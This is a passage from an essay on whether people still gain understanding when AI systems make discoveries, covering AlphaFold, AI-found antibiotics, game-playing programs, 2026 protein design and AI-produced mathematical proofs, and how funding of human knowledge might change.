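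Zittrain thought that machine-learning systems generally could not explain their answers in terms people could follow. That is less true of 2026's language models, which can give reasons in plain words, though the reasons may be wrong.

### Why people might not learn from a machine

A machine's solution may have no explanation that a person could use. A protein might stick to its target because of hundreds of small forces that nearly cancel out, and an accurate account of them might be as long as the simulation. Krenn and Champion are more optimistic and argue that whenever a machine solves a problem that people can't, its solution "must contain new ideas and tricks" for people to learn. This is plausible for an optical experiment with a dozen parts. But a machine can also succeed by trying more combinations than a person could, and then there may be nothing to learn except which combination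 worked.

In other cases a usable explanation exists, but nobody has extracted it. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google found that a neural network could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it would correctly identify which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information, and the network's output did not show them where to look.

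A company may also find the explanation and keep it private. If chemists at a drug company work out why their model favours certain molecules, they have good reason not to tell their rivals.

In the joint-product model, an explanation that is missing or hasn't been extracted lowers *m*, the knowledge produced per dollar of technology spending, while secrecy lowers *s*, the share of that knowledge that becomes public. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which has happened, because a company may publish the same thing whether it lacks an explanation or is keeping one secret.

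### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues called it an oracle because it gave answers without a theory of folding. They added that it might later contribute to human understanding.

To learn how sperm attach to eggs, Victoria Deneke and colleagues used AlphaFold to look for sperm proteins that might fit together. It predicted that a little-known protein called TMEM81 joins two others that biologists already knew were essential. In a 2024 paper they confirmed that the three form a complex, and that male fish and mice without TMEM81 are infertile. The biologists still couldn't say how AlphaFold had made the prediction, but they now knew more about fertilisation. Krenn and colleagues call this a computational microscope, because people use the machine to observe something they otherwise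 couldn't, then work out what it means.

Researchers have also learned a little about how AlphaFold works. It normally relies on comparisons with related proteins from other species. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov withheld those comparisons and gave it candidate shapes instead, some nearly right and some badly wrong. AlphaFold could still distinguish the good shapes from the bad. They concluded that it had learned an approximation of a protein's physical energy, and that it uses the comparisons mainly to find roughly the right shape to start from. They could run this experiment because DeepMind had released the program. The experiment did not produce a theory simple enough to predict folds without a computer, so by de Regt's criterion folding remains only partly understood.

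### Antibiotics

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues tested 2,335 molecules against the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. They used it to score about 6,000 other compounds. One of the highest-scoring was a molecule that researchers had once studied as a diabetes drug, which the team renamed halicin. The score did not explain how halicin worked. The team learned through laboratory experiments that it disrupts the difference in acidity across the cell membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy.

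In later projects, machines supplied more of the explanation. Felix Wong and colleagues screened 12 million compounds for activity against a different bacterium, and had software identify which part of each high-scoring molecule accounted for its score. They used those fragments to find a new structural class of antibiotics, and chemists had a structure they could modify. In 2025 Stokes's group reported enterololin, a drug candidate aimed at bacteria that worsen Crohn's disease. A second AI program predicted which bacterial protein it attaches to, and experiments confirmed the prediction. The team says this took about six months, while such work often takes up to two years. In the debt calculation, AI was raising *q* as well as *a*.

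These groups worked largely in universities, where scientists earn credit for explaining a drug as well as for finding it. A company might have stopped at the score without looking for a mechanism, since American regulators approved modafinil without a known one. The antibiotic cases show that people can often explain a machine's discovery, but are weak evidence that a company would pay for the explanation.

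### Experiments designed to be readable

Mario Krenn's own field shows that developers can raise the chance of learning from a machine. His group writes programs that design experiments in quantum optics, in which physicists send single photons, or particles of light, through arrangements of crystals, mirrors and detectors. The programs found arrangements no physicist had thought of, including, in 2017, a new way to entangle photons. But according to Krenn and Champion, the group usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked.

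Around 2019 the group read de Regt and decided to build his criterion into the software. Their next program, Theseus, represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes every part the design doesn't need. People can usually understand immediately what remains. When Theseus found a way to produce a certain kind of entanglement between simple two-level particles, the physicists saw the structure that made it work and extended it to particles with more levels. This meets de Regt's criterion, because they used the idea on a new problem without running the search again.

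This evidence comes from the program's developers, who had no comparison group. Quantum optics also suits the method because its designs have few parts, which all follow exact rules. A protein would probably stop working if parts were removed until a person could understand it. Still, Theseus shows that *m* is partly a choice, just as a farmer can choose a breed of sheep for its wool. Krenn's group made that choice because it wanted the ideas as well as the experiments.

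### Enzymes and proteins in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme from a family known for copying RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

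*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems of this type. Its agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for people to review. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them, so the scientists could follow why it thought the system was worth their attention.

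Anthropic published a preprint, so anyone can learn that the system exists. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. But nobody knows what the system does, and the team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the announcement had become controversial by October.

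Biologists once lacked an explanation for CRISPR too. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but it took until 2007 for experiments to confirm that it defends bacteria against viruses. We can therefore infer little about AI from the lack of an explanation. The discovery also isn't a byproduct of technology in the relevant sense, because Anthropic set up the laboratory to do fundamental biology. Its cost counts as direct spending on science, *D*, even though a company paid.

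Protein design is a better test, since the aim is a working product. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported on an attempt to design small proteins that bind to 15 targets, an early step in developing some drugs. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran specialist design programs and selected the candidates, while people did little beyond approving its requests and ordering the proteins. Independent laboratories found that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

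Anthropic could explain one of its failures better than one of its successes. None of its 90 designs for binding a bacterial protein called MBP worked, probably because MBP is flexible and has a smooth surface that offers little to hold on to. On TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, one Claude model succeeded where a generally more capable one failed, and Anthropic wrote that it was "not sure why". It released the prompts and all the data, including the failures. Its 1,320 designs add substantially to the public data, since the two largest public collections of such designs hold about 5,700 between them. Outside researchers now have material for an explanation, but someone still has to do the research.

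OpenAI's protein designs came with something closer to an explanation. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published in November, describes models that design proteins using reasoning and code. One target was IL-7Rα, part of a receptor in the immune system. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the model first proposed how the designed protein might interact with the target, then wrote code to explore shapes that would support the interaction. A Japanese report, らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that the models' written reasoning and code "suggest they draw on" mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

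A biochemist could use a proposed interaction in other designs if it is the real reason the protein binds, but that is uncertain. Across five targets, 35 of the 322 designs bound, and the model may have produced equally plausible reasons for the 287 that didn't. Specialist programs also supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test, so the model's reasoning covers only part of the design process. Someone could test a proposed reason by changing the amino acids at the supposed point of contact and seeing whether the protein still binds.

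People might learn more from being able to control the model precisely. 凤凰网 reports that users can ask in ordinary language for a given number of helices, or for a particular amino acid to be buried where the proteins meet. A scientist could then vary one feature at a time and measure the effect to find out which features matter. But a drug company might not pay for those extra experiments once it had a protein that worked.

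### People who learned from machines

The strongest evidence against the fourth premise comes from studies that measured what people could do before and after they learned something from a machine. The work on retinal photographs is one example. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to tell men's eyes from women's, and used software to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. From these highlights they listed 14 possible differences. Nine held up in a new set of photographs, and five of those held up again in another. Men's retinas, for example, had longer blood vessels with more branches.

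They then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists who had done no better than chance at telling the photographs apart, and the ophthalmologists' scores rose significantly. They had extracted an explanation from a network as a list of testable statements, which doctors could use without a computer. The doctors had learned which features differ between men and women, although they still didn't know why.

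Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried something similar with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched for patterns of activity inside its network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. Four leading grandmasters then attempted positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and attempted new positions. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

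The 2025 study had no control group, and each grandmaster saw only a few positions, so some of the gain may have come from practice or luck. But it came close to the teaching test that Krenn's group proposed, since the players had to apply an idea to new positions. They also learned the concepts from examples alone, without a verbal explanation. Some machine knowledge may pass to people this way, as tacit knowledge.

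The evidence from Go covers far more people. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a later program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also began to deviate from previously recorded games earlier in a match, and their new moves were more often good.

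Professionals could have memorised some better openings without knowing why they were better, and other things changed after 2016, including the spread of strong Go programs that anyone could study at home. Even so, a rise in both quality and novelty is hard to explain if people simply copied the machine.

Go programs also have weaknesses that people can learn to exploit. A research team trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a superhuman player, and found that KataGo misjudged large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied how to exploit this flaw and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. This illustrates Zittrain's first worry, since the flaw had not shown up in years of excellent play.

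Games are a favorable test of whether people learn from machines. A program can rate a player's move immediately, while a chemist may wait weeks for a result. People also still pay to watch humans play each other, so a professional who learns from a machine earns more. A company that wants a drug has no comparable reason to make sure its chemists learn anything.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and their progress affects how much people could learn from a machine that comes without an explanation. Nobody can fully explain how a large model works, but researchers can sometimes work out what some of its internal activity represents and put that into words.

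People can learn from a partial explanation, as the grandmasters did without knowing how AlphaZero works as a whole. A sentence describing what a model represents could give a biologist a good starting hypothesis. But it could also be fluent and false, so it would need the sort of checking that Delavari's team gave its 14 candidates, nine of which failed. Researchers who study models mainly to make them safer will not necessarily build the tools that a chemist needs.

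### Producing more and understanding less

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI could lead to science in which "we produce more but understand less". They worried that a scientist who gets accurate predictions from a model may mistakenly believe she understands the phenomenon, and that researchers across a field may believe they are exploring every promising question when they are exploring only those that suit AI. If so, scientists might not notice that explanations are missing, and nobody would ask for money to find them.

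Messeri and Crockett supported their argument with psychological evidence that people overestimate their own understanding, but they did not measure the effect of AI on science. Their claim about narrowing now has some support. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed tens of millions of papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics covered shrank by nearly 5%. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, which would inflate the first figure.

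Their critics can reply that scientists have always relied on instruments and results they could not explain themselves, and that machines can lead people to try more things. Go players became more original after AlphaGo, though someone worried about monoculture would have expected them to become more alike. The ophthalmologists learned something no person had known before. But in both cases somebody wanted people to learn. The players were competing with one another, and Delavari's team had set out to teach.

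*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an experience that partly supports each side. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and it found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but of little scientific interest. They became more useful when he worked with specialists who knew which questions mattered in their fields. Those specialists had learned their fields before Claude could do such calculations.

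## Mathematics in 2026: solved problems and human understanding

It is easier in mathematics than in biology to confirm that a result is correct without understanding it. A mathematician can check a proof without following any of it by giving it to Lean, a program that checks every step against the axioms. A biologist who gets a protein design from a machine still has to test it, and may learn something from the tests.

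In 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could read them. OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), said that proofs were going from scarce to abundant, and that people might not be able to check and understand them fast enough.

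### Why famous problems measured understanding

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Almost nothing useful follows from the statement. But Ernst Kummer proved many cases of it in the 1840s with what he called ideal numbers, which became a foundation of modern number theory, although historians think he developed them mainly for another problem. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1995 by connecting two kinds of mathematical object, elliptic curves and modular forms, and number theorists still use his methods. In the joint-product model, the theorem was the main product and the methods were the byproduct, but here the byproduct was worth more.

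The topologist William Thurston wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* quoted more of the passage, where Thurston said that famous results matter for "their role in challenging our understanding". Nobody can directly observe how well a field understands its subject. But when the best people have failed at a problem for a century, whoever finally solves it has probably had a new idea, and anyone can see that the problem is solved.

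Such a measure can stop working once people pursue it for its own sake. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments try to use them for control. Suppose people solve 10 famous problems in a decade, and 9 of the solutions contain an idea that others can use. The number of solved problems is then a good guide to progress. Now suppose machines solve another 200, and people extract a usable idea from 20 of those solutions. The number of solved problems has risen twenty-one-fold, but usable ideas have only roughly tripled.

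In that example, people still understand more than they did before. Understanding falls only if the machines' success reduces what people would have learned on their own. For instance, if machines had solved the original 10 problems first and people had extracted ideas from only three of the solutions, people would have had six fewer ideas. Critics of the AI companies argue both that the measure has failed and that people are learning less, but the first is much easier to show.

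### What mathematicians reward

Mathematicians also use theorems to decide whom to hire. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes the unwritten rules: definitions earn no credit, expository writing counts against its author, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, uses his own career as an example. He thinks his most innovative work was a set of definitions in a branch of algebra called Garside theory. The hard part was sensing that a certain kind of theorem ought to exist and finding the language to express it. After that, the proof took only a few pages. He never submitted the paper to a journal, though other mathematicians cited it and its language appears in a 700-page book. He made his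 reputation by using one of the definitions to settle a classical conjecture.

Bessis also announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody else had much reason to write up a result he had already claimed. Scientists gain little by being second, as Dasgupta and David explained, and anyone who writes up someone else's theorem is second. An AI company that announces a hundred theorems may create the same problem for each of them. One man's career doesn't show how common this is, but the incentive he describes applies to anyone who needs a job in mathematics.

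### Two declarations

Mathematicians had organised a response before the Navier–Stokes result. After a conference in the Netherlands in 2025, 16 participants spent eight months writing a statement of principles, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It holds that a proof should establish that a result is true and explain why. Mathematicians need that understanding to apply results and ask good new questions. The group worries about plausible but faulty proofs, missing credit and results announced by press release. It also fears that researchers will choose problems because machines can solve them, and that "broader understanding of the field may be permanently lost".

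The declaration also explains why AI companies care about pure mathematics. Computers can check formal proofs, which gives companies an almost unlimited supply of feedback for training their models. A proof that no person understands is as useful for this training as any other. Many of the companies expect the training to improve a model's reasoning in general. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, wants mathematics to flourish independently of the AI market. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by the time Harris wrote, nine days after its release.

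OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. Three days later, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which objected to using mathematical problems as a benchmark. Tao's signature attracted particular attention because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

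The medallists assume that the purpose of mathematics is conceptual understanding and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. Most mathematicians seem to agree that understanding matters, but some value solving problems just as highly, so this assumption is more disputable than it appears.

They then argue that solving a famous problem used to be a "certain sign" of new insights, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. "Certain" is too strong. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly two thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that they had learned little from the proof. Still, a century of failed attempts had taught people a great deal about networks, and the complaints show how unusual the proof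 was.

The medallists say AI companies have broken this connection by rushing to announce solutions, leaving no time to write the results up properly, isolate the new methods or cite the work they depend on. A company could address much of this complaint by publishing more slowly and carefully.

The medallists' most serious claim is that mass production of true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground". Supervisors often give students problems less for the answers than to develop their skills. If machines supply the answers, students may not develop those skills, and there may be too few mathematicians willing to take up the ideas the machines produce and pass them on. The medallists offer no measurements to support this, and in September 2026 it was too early for anyone to have good ones.

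They don't oppose AI in mathematics and accept that it could speed up genuine understanding. They think the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology, and that other professions will face the same conflict between producing a result and learning from the work.

### Mathematicians who disagreed

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong.

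This is a good objection to the claim that mathematics has one primary goal, but it matters less for funding. A mathematician may solve problems for pleasure, just as a radar engineer may enjoy building radar. Taxpayers have a reason to pay for the work only if it benefits somebody else. Pure mathematicians mostly benefited other people by giving them ideas they could use and by teaching students.

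Gowers also tells a story that supports the medallists. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by subtracting each cube from the next. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next row is 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant row, and that the constant is *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He never found a proof, but when he later studied these sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself.

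However, Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. Gowers learned from the problem because he didn't know that. A machine's solution doesn't have to stop a student from learning in the same way if the student, like an 11-year-old, has a reason not to look it up. A doctoral student who needs a publishable theorem has no such reason.

Gowers's research in Cambridge is a better example of what machines can displace. His group wanted computers to find proofs, and tried to do this by working out how people find them. Building the technology required understanding, as the third premise of the argument about funding says. Language models then learned to prove interesting theorems without that understanding, and the group lost one of its main reasons for the work. Gowers still thinks the question is worth studying for its own sake, but someone would now have to pay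 for the knowledge directly.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have always been selective about what they understand and routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not worked through. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a kind of algebraic symmetry, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully understand. Using a machine's verified proof would extend this practice. He also compares mathematics with navigation, where finding longitude once required great ingenuity and now requires only a satellite receiver and no expertise.

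He is right about individuals, since a number theorist can build on a machine-checked result in topology much as she would on a colleague's. But somebody understood each part of the classification, and she could have asked that person whether the method would work on her own problem. The comparison with navigation has the same weakness. Sailors can ignore how satellite positioning works because engineers understand it well enough to correct the clocks for relativity.

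Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared with Nguyen's, blames mathematicians. He writes that nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' aims. Universities spent decades rewarding people for producing papers, he argues, so it would be strange to blame machines for being good at what the profession chose to reward. He thinks the medallists wasted an opportunity to demand different rewards. Bessis's experience supports him.

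Doğan also asks why anyone assumes that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The question is fair, since a language model can already answer a reader's questions about a proof, which a textbook can't. If he is right, machines could do much of the work of making difficult proofs readable. But people would still have to read them, and under the current reward system a young mathematician might benefit more from using the machine to produce another theorem.

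### How progress could stall

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has described where those rewards could lead. The organisers of OpenAI's August meeting on the future of mathematics asked him to describe a future that everyone would like to avoid. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) supposes that AI becomes better than people at all of mathematics but progress stalls anyway. He did not offer this as a prediction.

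His story starts with trends he could already see. The number of combinatorics papers posted each week had risen sharply. Researchers were posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where they answer each other's questions, and he attributes much of the decline since early 2025 to AI. Three groups had proved the same conjecture almost simultaneously with very similar arguments, and at least two of the proofs came from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were repeating each other's results. Most of this duplicated work added little beyond the cost of running the models.

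Litt argues that if universities go on rewarding papers, the best career strategy will be to play a "slot machine for conjectures" by asking a model to pick problems, solve them and check the work. A person could produce several short, correct papers a day this way without learning anything from them. Researchers would also have reason to keep unfinished work private, because once a model can rebuild a paper from a few key ideas, anyone who describes such work risks losing the credit for it. Several colleagues had told Litt that, for this reason, they would no longer discuss work in progress.

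In the joint-product model, this secrecy among academics, rather than companies, would reduce *s*, the share of knowledge that becomes public. The evidence is thin, since MathOverflow had been declining for years as people moved to other sites, and the personal accounts come from only a handful of colleagues. But it is more direct evidence of harm to the way mathematicians teach one another than anything in either declaration.

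Litt's second essay, *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), gives a more hopeful version. He points out that if the goal were to prove theorems, a computer could apply rules to the axioms forever, and nobody would call that mathematics. He then imagines a far better machine, which understands its results, writes beautiful explanations and asks deeper questions than people do. People would still have to learn its answers to understand them. He would therefore protect seminars, chance conversations and students who knock on a professor's door, and worry less about journals and peer review.

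He also warns against rewarding people for whatever machines currently do badly, such as developing theories or writing clear explanations. Models improve faster than universities change their rules. Giving more credit for definitions and exposition may therefore not solve Bessis's problem, because machines may soon produce those too.

### What people learned from the proofs

In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2*ⁿ* attempts. The hypothesis said that no method could do fundamentally better: in the worst case, every method needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps for some fixed positive number *c*. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who announced the news on his blog,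 reported that OpenAI's method takes a number of steps that grows roughly like

exp(*n* / √log *n*).

The exponent is *n* multiplied by 1/√log *n*, a fraction that eventually falls below any fixed positive number, so the hypothesis is false. But the fraction falls so slowly that *n* has to rise from a thousand to a trillion to halve it. The method is therefore unlikely to speed up any practical calculation, and most of its value lies in what people can learn from it. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, so researchers needed to find out which of them still held.

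Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs. People can rarely simplify a proof without understanding which parts of it matter. The medallists feared losing this kind of simplification, but here it took a month rather than years.

The simpler proof is the best evidence from 2026 that people can learn from a machine's proof, but the case was favourable. The hypothesis was central to a large field, so experts had strong reason to set aside other work. They may also have used AI to find the simpler proof, which would make it weaker evidence of what people had understood.

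Most machine proofs get much less attention. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, the successes from about 4,000 problems that its model had tried. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of them. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result, or about 2,200 hours for the whole set. A specialist who needed two weeks to understand each manuscript would need nearly 30 years to understand them all.

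A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised another 14. According to 凤凰网, the model had used +1 in one proof where the paper's convention required −1. As a result, a count that should have been zero was not, and the proof failed. Two other manuscripts relied on the same construction. Only about 42% of the main results had come with material that Lean could check. The mistake is a practical reason to want human readers, but that reason is weakening as OpenAI adds more machine-checked proofs. Once Lean has checked everything, people will need to read the proofs only if they want to learn from them.

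Most readers have always found new proofs incomprehensible, and some people now find the machine's proofs unreadable. Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said he couldn't get through the first few pages of the Navier–Stokes proof. In 1993 Kevin Buzzard, then a second-year graduate student in number theory, went to the first of the three lectures in which Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He found it "completely incomprehensible" and skipped the other two. He is now a leading expert on turning that proof into a form a computer can check.

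Buzzard was in the middle of that project when one of Anthropic's internal models wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard ran the checks himself and confirmed the result in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The proof has more than 13.4 million lines and takes nearly 20 times as long to process as Lean's entire mathematics library. Bailey (2026) reports in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that Wiles's paper was 129 pages long and took months to verify. This comparison makes Wiles's proof look shorter than it is, because his paper relied on many earlier results that the model had to write out as well.

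Mathematicians had understood the argument in this proof for three decades, and the model followed a 1995 account of it, though people often cite the proof as an example of machines outrunning human understanding. Buzzard wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", since he had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem was true. He was excited that machines could soon check new research as people write it, and expose the places where a paper assumes something "known to the experts". That would put some of the field's tacit knowledge in writing, where outsiders and students could learn it. Litt is less sure, because he has seen formal versions that differed from the English text in ways a reader might not notice.

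### What the funders of mathematics are paying for

OpenAI changed its approach on 26 October, when it released the refutation along with results in mathematics and physics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new results and advise on how to release them. The company thus accepted much of what the medallists had said about the difference between a proof and understanding, and left most of the work of understanding to other people.

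Some of those people will get paid. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million and will also provide models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude. The foundation will run the programme and spend the money on activities such as workshops and conferences. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented OpenAI's share as a response to its critics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) counted 719 manuscripts after the withdrawals. Dividing all $15 million among them would give about $21,000 each, which might pay a young researcher for a few months. But the programme has a broader purpose, and the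 models keep producing new results.

The programme pays separately for human understanding, which used to come with the theorem. Until 2026 a funder didn't have to choose between answers, understanding and trained people, because a grant to a good mathematician tended to produce all three. A funder that wanted only answers could now buy each one for the price of a few hours of computing.

A British public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, gave Buzzard £1 million over five years. In return, he promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, to add basic objects of modern number theory to Lean's shared library, and to write an interactive document through which people could explore the modern proof. Anthropic went further on the theorem than he had promised to. The library additions and the document remain unfinished, and Buzzard doubts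 that Anthropic will write the document, because he expects it to consider its job done.

Most public money for mathematics pays for people rather than for particular theorems, and universities have to choose those people. In November, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discussed on their theoretical computer science blog, *Computational Complexity*, how departments should judge theorists when they admit students, hire and promote. Counting hard theorems worked tolerably well while only people could prove them. A department that keeps counting will find it increasingly hard to tell a candidate who understands the subject from one who has access to a good AI model.

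## What follows if invention stops producing human knowledge

Mathematicians can argue that understanding was always their real product, but in most of the economy it was a byproduct of something people wanted more. In the hypothetical country used earlier, people gain 35 units of public knowledge a year. The table uses the joint-product model, *K* = *yT* + *D*, to show how far that total (*K*) would fall if machines cut the knowledge yield (*y*) to 0.05, and how much of the loss more spending on technology (*T*) or science (*D*) would make up.

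| | *T* | *y* | *D* | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0.20 | 15 | 35 |
| The yield falls | 100 | 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| The yield falls and technology spending doubles | 200 | 0.05 | 15 | 25 |
| The yield falls and technology spending quadruples | 400 | 0.05 | 15 | 35 |
| The yield falls and the science budget doubles | 100 | 0.05 | 30 | 35 |

Spending on technology will produce less human knowledge than before only if the knowledge gained per dollar falls faster than spending grows. Someone who expects AI to set off a boom in invention can therefore expect people to learn much less per dollar but as much overall.

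Cheaper invention does not guarantee higher spending, though. Suppose the country buys 10 inventions a year at a price of 10 each, and the price falls to 1. Technology spending then reaches 400 only if the country buys 400 inventions a year, forty times as many. If it buys 50, *T* falls to 50 and technology contributes 2.5 units of knowledge instead of 20.

The price may not fall that far, because someone still has to test what the machines come up with. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) predicts that the cost of a new hypothesis will approach zero while the cost of testing it in the physical world stays high. The cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, after inflation, and better drug design doesn't create more volunteers for trials. Technology spending could therefore grow a great deal, but much of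 the increase would pay for trials, which are better at establishing whether a drug works than why. The yield of knowledge might therefore fall further as spending rose.

### Whether knowledge inside machines would be enough

*K* counts only knowledge that people share, so a fall in *K* does harm only if knowledge inside machines is a poor substitute.

Optimists expect AI to relieve the shortage of scientists. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%, because the most able people tended to be doing research already. Scientists also take decades to train, and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Smith thinks AI removes both limits, because a country can get more AI researchers by building data centres, and each AI researcher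 can absorb a field's literature quickly and change direction more easily than a person can. In an earlier essay, *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he expects many new findings to follow, "possibly with humans in the loop, possibly without".

Smith expects AI to show scientists where the frontier of their field lies, and he does not claim that human understanding has become unnecessary, but his argument can be extended in that direction. Most people already rely on knowledge that other people hold. An antibiotic helps a patient wherever the person who understands it lives. She might be no worse off if nobody understood it, provided a machine could answer questions about the drug, warn doctors when it was likely to fail and design its successor. Callaghan (2025), in *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery*, argues that ideas are ceasing to be scarce and that the hard part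 will be matching them to human needs. He supports this with theory rather than evidence.

The patient would depend on whoever controls the machine. Once scientists have published an explanation, nobody can take it back, but a company that keeps knowledge inside its model can raise the price, withdraw the model or go bankrupt. The knowledge is still non-rival but has become excludable. Competition between AI companies would reduce this danger, as would models that anyone can download. The danger is a reason to keep knowledge accessible, and only indirectly a reason for people to understand it themselves.

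### Judging safety and choosing goals

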